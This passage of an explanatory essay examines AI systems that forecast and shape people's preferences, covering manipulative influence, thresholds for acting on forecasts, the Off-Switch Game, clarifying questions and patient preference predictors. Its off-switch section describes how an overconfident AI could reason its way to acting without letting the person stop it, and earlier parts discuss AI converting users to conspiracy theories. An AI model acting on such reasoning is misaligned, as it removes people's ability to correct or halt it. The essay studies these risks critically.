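An AI that plans only one step ahead has no incentive to convert Bob, because its plan includes the penalty of −100 but none of the later gains. It also can't learn forms of influence that take many steps. But clickbait gets an immediate click, and people lose trust in the site only later, so planning further ahead can make an AI avoid it. That was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer-term planning. How far ahead an AI should plan therefore depends on which kind of influence its designer is more worried about.

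Kirk and colleagues' results show the same problem in real people. A developer who compared the friendly and colder versions after one conversation would have seen the friendly one ahead by 11 points, but most of that lead later disappeared. Companies often train models on judgments of single conversations, so they may overestimate how much people will like a friendly AI after a month.

### Why influence can't simply be banned

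Teachers and therapists change what people want, and that is often why people go to them. Someone may finish a statistics course wanting a different career. Carroll and co-authors describe Charlie, who asks a therapy chatbot for help but at first approves of his own unhealthy ways of thinking. A chatbot that left his preferences unchanged would not help him. Even answering a factual question can change what someone wants, so an AI that had to avoid all influence could say very little.

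A girl who hates her first violin lessons and later loves playing would have the same scores as Bob. Her earlier self would score the lessons at −100 and her later self would score them at +100. Designers therefore couldn't use those numbers alone to approve of the lessons and reject the conspiracy theories. They would need other facts, such as whether the AI told the truth, and whether the person knew what it was trying to do and could stop.

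Influence is not legitimate just because it works by giving people information. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, models told to use facts and evidence were 27% more persuasive than models simply told to persuade, but the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

Carroll and co-authors suggest extending their model so that people can score changes in their own preferences. Giang, who wishes he cared more for frivolity, could then give that change a high score, and Bob could give his conversion a low one. But after converting, Bob might score it highly, so designers would still have to decide whether to use his earlier score or his later one.

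## How accurate a forecast must be before an AI acts on it

A forecast can be wrong even when the AI has not influenced the person, and how much the error matters depends on what the AI does with the forecast. Suppose the Dutch nurse has said she wants to stay in the Netherlands, but her AI assistant predicts that in three years she will want to live in Canada. The Canadian hospital needs an answer to its job offer by Friday. The assistant could tell her what it predicts, or ask whether she would like to reconsider. It could accept the job provisionally, leaving her a month to withdraw, or accept irrevocably and give notice on her flat. A far more powerful AI might arrange her whole life around what it calculated she would want on reflection.

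### Deriving the threshold

Suppose that acting on a forecast gains G if the forecast is right and loses L if it is wrong, compared with following what the person wants now. If p is the chance that the forecast is right, the average result of acting is

p × G − (1 − p) × L.

The expected gain from acting on a forecast is above zero only if p, the chance that the forecast is right, is greater than L/(G + L), where G is the gain if it is right and L is the loss if it is wrong. If the loss is three times the gain, the AI should act only when the forecast has more than a 75% chance of being right. The table uses invented losses and sets the gain at 1.

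| Use of the forecast | Loss if wrong | Chance of being right needed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Telling her | 0.1 | 9% |
| Asking her | 0.25 | 20% |
| Accepting provisionally | 1 | 50% |
| Accepting for good | 3 | 75% |
| Optimising for what she would want on reflection | unknown | unknown |

Eric Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) derives such a threshold for LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's emails and decided whether to open the calendar. The threshold is higher in some circumstances, such as when the user is concentrating on something else, because an unwanted calendar is then more annoying.

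LookOut could also ask the nurse, which creates two thresholds. Suppose she would answer correctly, but the time and attention this takes count as a loss of 0.15. If a correct action gains 1 and a mistake loses 3, asking is better than doing nothing when p, the chance of being right, is above 15%, and better than acting when p is below 95%. A 75% chance of being right is therefore no longer enough to justify acting when LookOut can ask.

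An agent needs permission as well as an accurate forecast. In *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), an agent that doesn't know whether the user has authorised an action may ask, but must not act without authorisation. Whether an agent should act can also depend on its experience with the user. In *Vision* (2026), for example, a home assistant adjusts the lights itself if it has repeatedly seen what someone likes in that situation, but only suggests a change the first time.

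The formula also doesn't specify who judges the gains and losses. People who think AI should follow current preferences may count overriding the nurse as a loss even if she is later glad. If that loss is W, the AI should act only if p is above (L + W)/(G + L). With a gain of 1, a loss of 3 and a W of 0.5, the threshold rises from 75% to 87.5%. If W is as large as the gain, the AI shouldn't act even when it is certain she will be glad. Two people who agree on a forecaster's accuracy could therefore still disagree about whether it should ever act. The formula can't be used at all if the nurse has no settled future preference, because p is then undefined.

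### What the birth models would be allowed to do

Among the Dutch birth models, the best survey model had a precision of 91% and the best register model had 55%. If the threshold is 75%, only the survey model is precise enough to act on. It would remain so until a mistake did about ten times as much harm as a success did good. For the register model, that limit is about 1.2 times.

This is only an illustration, partly because the models predicted births, not wants. The 91% comes from only about 64 predicted births, in a group where births were unusually common. The threshold also applies to forecasts that contradict what a person wants now, whereas many of the survey model's correct predictions were about people who had said they hoped for a child. Suppose 90 of 100 predictions agree with people's stated wishes and 86 of those come true, while only 5 of the other 10 do. The model would be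 right 91% of the time overall, but only 50% of the time when its predictions contradict those wishes.

An average can also understate how accurate a model's most confident predictions are. The register model might pass if an AI acted only on those predictions, provided that events the model rated 90% likely happened about 90% of the time.

### What raises the bar

*Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026) points out that a level of uncertainty that is acceptable before a reversible action may be unacceptable before an irreversible one. If the nurse can still withdraw, a wrong forecast leaves her with some paperwork, but she can't easily return to her old life once the AI has sold her house. The threshold for acting rises to 95% if the loss from a wrong forecast is 19 times the gain from a right one, and to 99% if it is 99 times the gain. Waiting may also be worth more than acting, because next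 year she will know more about what she wants.

When millions of people rely on the same model, one error can affect them all. If a million people each have a different adviser, and each adviser has a 10% chance of being wrong, about 100,000 people will get bad advice. If they all use one model with a 10% chance of a fault that affects everyone, the average number is the same, but there is a one in ten chance that all million will get bad advice at once. This can be worse than a million separate mistakes because the effects can add up. For example, if they all sell their homes in the same month, prices will fall, and there may be nobody who chose differently and could show them what went wrong.

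Consulting several models may not help much. Sivak and colleagues found that the top five register models all missed the same 21% of people who had a child. If each had missed 36%, as the best one did, and their errors had been independent, all five would have missed only 0.6%. Combining the models didn't improve the predictions either.

A model can be accurate enough overall but not for a group it has little information about. Suppose it is right for 85% of the majority but only 60% of a minority that makes up a tenth of its users. Its overall accuracy is 82.5%, so it passes a 75% threshold, although it shouldn't act on its forecasts about the minority. Forecasts based on the group average failed in this way for people with an unusual sense of humour. Developers should therefore apply the threshold to each group separately, but they need to test enough people in each. If a model is right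 about 35 of 50 people, its true accuracy for that group could plausibly be between 56% and 81%.

An AI that picks the option with the best forecast tends to pick one whose forecast is too high, and searching more options tends to make the error larger. Suppose a nurse could live 1,000 different lives, all of which she would rate 5 out of 10, and the AI's forecasts of her ratings have random errors of about one point. The highest forecast will typically be about 8.2, and the AI will choose that life because of the error. With only ten lives to choose from, the highest forecast would be about 6.5.

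Systematic errors are more dangerous. If the forecaster has learned that people who rarely complain are usually content, a powerful optimiser might get an excellent forecast by moving the nurse somewhere with nobody to complain to. Even if the forecaster was accurate for nearly all the lives in its training data, the search for a high forecast has led to a life where the forecaster is wrong.

Repeated checking can have a similar effect. Arbital warns developers against making a dozen attempts to define coherent extrapolated volition and keeping the first that passes, because that attempt would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were all hidden. Nobody can measure p for an extrapolated target, so the threshold can't justify acting, however small the loss from a mistake might seem.

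### Reasons for an AI to keep asking

Designers can try to build AI that remains uncertain about what people want. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) studied a robot that tries to benefit a person but doesn't know exactly what they want. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let the person stop it.

Suppose a plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the nurse and a 40% chance of being worth -10. If the AI goes ahead, the average result is 2. If it lets her decide and she always decides correctly, the average is 6, because she will stop the plan if it is bad. The AI therefore has a reason to leave her in control even without a rule requiring it.

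This reason weakens if she makes mistakes. If she decides wrongly 30% of the time, the average falls to 3, which is still better than going ahead. When the possible gain and loss are equal, as they are here, letting her decide is better as long as she is wrong less often than the AI. But an AI that is 95% sure, and estimates that she is wrong 10% of the time, will conclude that it should go ahead without her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think this is sometimes right, and that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, for example, shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

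Better forecasts would therefore give such an AI less reason to let people decide, and so would evidence that people misjudge their own future feelings. This would be especially dangerous if the AI were overconfident. If it were 95% confident when it should be 60% confident, it would override many people it ought to have asked. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when people are imperfectly rational, the robot will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain. Too much uncertainty is also a problem. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) explains that a robot that constantly checks with people is too inefficient to be useful.

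*AssistanceZero* (2025) argues that the common practice of training a model to produce a single highly rated answer gives it little incentive to ask what the user meant. The paper's assistant, which starts out uncertain about the user's goal, was nearly as helpful as a human expert.

### What a question costs

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes REVOIR, an assistant that decides whether to ask the user a question before it acts. REVOIR lists several things the user might mean, simulates the user's answer in each case, and calculates how much that answer would improve its next action. It asks only if the expected improvement outweighs the user's time.

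In a test on household tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of simulated users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask clarifying questions, while asking roughly a fifth as many questions. It also did about 6 percentage points better than an assistant that always asked. In a separate test on ambiguous questions, where users could easily correct an answer, REVOIR often answered first and waited for corrections. Ordinary reasoning models asked for fewer clarifications when set to reason for longer, so more reasoning doesn't necessarily make an assistant more likely to check.

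The burden of answering an AI's questions depends on their quality as well as their number. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, gave an agent one penalty point for each question, plus up to one more if the question was hard to read and up to another if the agent didn't need the answer. They tested eight models on customer-service tasks with simulated users. Limiting the models to between one and three questions per task cut the penalty by 36% to 73%, and the models kept 86% to 94% of the reward they earned with unlimited questions. Checking each question against a record of the user's earlier answers cut the penalty by another 13%, with little loss of reward.

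Someone who uses several agents may have many of their questions to answer at once. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, modelled agents that could search for missing information, ask a person, or get on with other work. They found that an agent with other work may do better by asking sooner, because the person can answer while it works. They also proved that agents can't find the best order for their questions if each considers only its own task. A method that estimated how pairs of tasks delay each other reduced total costs by 18% to 31% on average, compared with three common rules for when to ask.

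These studies mostly concern practical requests, such as help choosing a product, where the simulated user has a definite preference and reveals it when asked. Wang and colleagues assume that every answer is correct. But the nurse may give a different answer next week, or work one out only because the AI asked. For a decision as large as emigration, asking more than once and in more than one way would be sensible, even though it takes more of her time.

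### When people believe the forecast

An AI may influence people just by telling them a forecast, because they can ignore it but may instead give it too much weight. Lee, Amores and colleagues (2024), in *Super-intelligence or Superstition?*, showed 238 people made-up predictions about how they would invest, supposedly from an AI, astrology or a personality test. People generally found the predictions convincing, and rated the AI's 0.66 points more valid than the astrological ones on a seven-point scale. Unfavourable predictions scored 1.19 points lower than favourable ones, and people who believed the astrological predictions were also more likely to believe the AI's. A person's acceptance of a forecast is therefore poor evidence that it is right.

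Believing in a predictor can also change what people do. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) ran experiments based on Newcomb's paradox, a philosophical puzzle, with 1,305 people. Participants could take two boxes or only the second. The first always held $1. The second held $3 if an AI had predicted that they would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The contents were fixed before participants chose, so taking both boxes always paid $1 more.

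In the largest experiment, between 42% and 45% of people took only the second box when they thought an AI had made a prediction, compared with 15.3% when they thought the contents were random. No AI had predicted anything, and the researchers had not told people that the supposed AI was accurate. In another experiment, people played five rounds and saw after each whether the prediction had been right. When the supposed AI predicted every time that they would take both boxes, 30.6% still took only the second box in the last round.

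Some philosophers think it is rational to take only the second box if the predictor is good enough, so these people were not necessarily confused. But they gave up a guaranteed dollar because of a predictor whose accuracy they knew nothing about. Predictions by human experts had a similar effect. In imagined everyday scenarios, people made the equivalent choice 36.6% of the time when a human expert had made a prediction, 26.7% when an AI had, and 10.6% when nobody had.

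A wrong forecast may therefore do more harm than the 0.1 in the table, even if the AI only tells the nurse about it. If she takes "you will want to live in Canada" as a fact about herself, she may stop asking whether she wants to go. The AI could reduce this risk by asking for her forecast before giving its own, and by telling her how often it has been wrong about similar people. Her forecast might also improve the prediction, as jobseekers' forecasts did in Germany.

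### Deciding for patients who cannot speak for themselves

Some people can't answer questions or object to a forecast. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes S, a 26-year-old woman with a severe brain injury after a cardiac arrest. Six months later, she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on a feeding tube. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents strongly disagree about whether she would want doctors to continue treatment.

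In the United States and many other places, the legal standard for surrogates is substituted judgment, which means choosing what the patient would choose if able, rather than what the surrogate prefers or thinks best. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides this standard into a factual question about what the patient would have decided and a moral claim that this is what should happen. A predictor can help only with the factual question. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* describes the main alternative to substituted judgment, which is to choose whatever best promotes the patient's overall wellbeing.

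In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed predicting patients' choices from surveys of similar people. According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, the model would use characteristics such as age, education and religion. Critics objected that such a model might predict accurately and still fail to respect the patient, because it would ignore her own reasons. Earp and colleagues therefore proposed training a language model on the patient's own emails, medical records and answers to questionnaires, ideally with permission she gave while well. This model would predict which treatment she would want, how she would want others to decide, and how sure she would be.

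The threshold works differently here because doctors can't avoid the decision by doing nothing. Continuing to feed S may be as much against her wishes as stopping. If wrongly stopping is three times as bad as wrongly continuing, they should stop only if there is more than a 75% chance that she would want them to. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) reports that an early prototype was right up to 70.6% of the time, about as often as human surrogates. A predictor like this isn't accurate enough to decide alone, but it might still help a family that would otherwise have to guess.

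Some critics object that a machine can't appreciate a patient's reasons. Earp and colleagues reply that nobody demands this of relatives. If a patient had told her husband last month that she would refuse a feeding tube, he could report this correctly without understanding why. Another objection is that patients may care how others reach a decision, and may not want an algorithm involved. Making the predictor voluntary addresses this only for patients who have said whether they want one.

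The predictor is also hard to test on the people who need it. S can't confirm a prediction, and if she recovered, the experience might have changed what she wants. Researchers can instead compare predictions with healthy people's answers to imagined cases. But in reply to the philosopher Ben Schwan, Earp and colleagues say that the predictor should aim at a patient's deeper values, not at every choice they would actually make. For example, it shouldn't reject an injection just because the patient had a morbid fear of needles. The predictor's target is therefore what the patient would want on reflection, and accurately predicting people's stated choices would not show that it can predict this.

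Several critics worry that families will find it hard to reject a numerical prediction. A mother who thinks the predictor is wrong may feel that she has to prove it. Earp and colleagues reply that families could decline to use the predictor, that they should receive counselling, and that people would remain responsible for the decision. They also think a disagreement with the prediction could reveal that a relative is following their own wishes instead of the patient's. But families can't easily forget a prediction once they have seen it, and the evidence on belief in AI predictions suggests that some families would trust even a poor one. Showing how uncertain the prediction is would help, though probably not completely.

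A suggestion from the bioethicists Angela Ballantyne and Rochelle Style would avoid much of this difficulty. The predictor could draft a person's instructions while they are still well, and they could then correct and approve the draft. S could fix a wrong prediction in a few minutes, and doctors would later follow a choice she had made herself.
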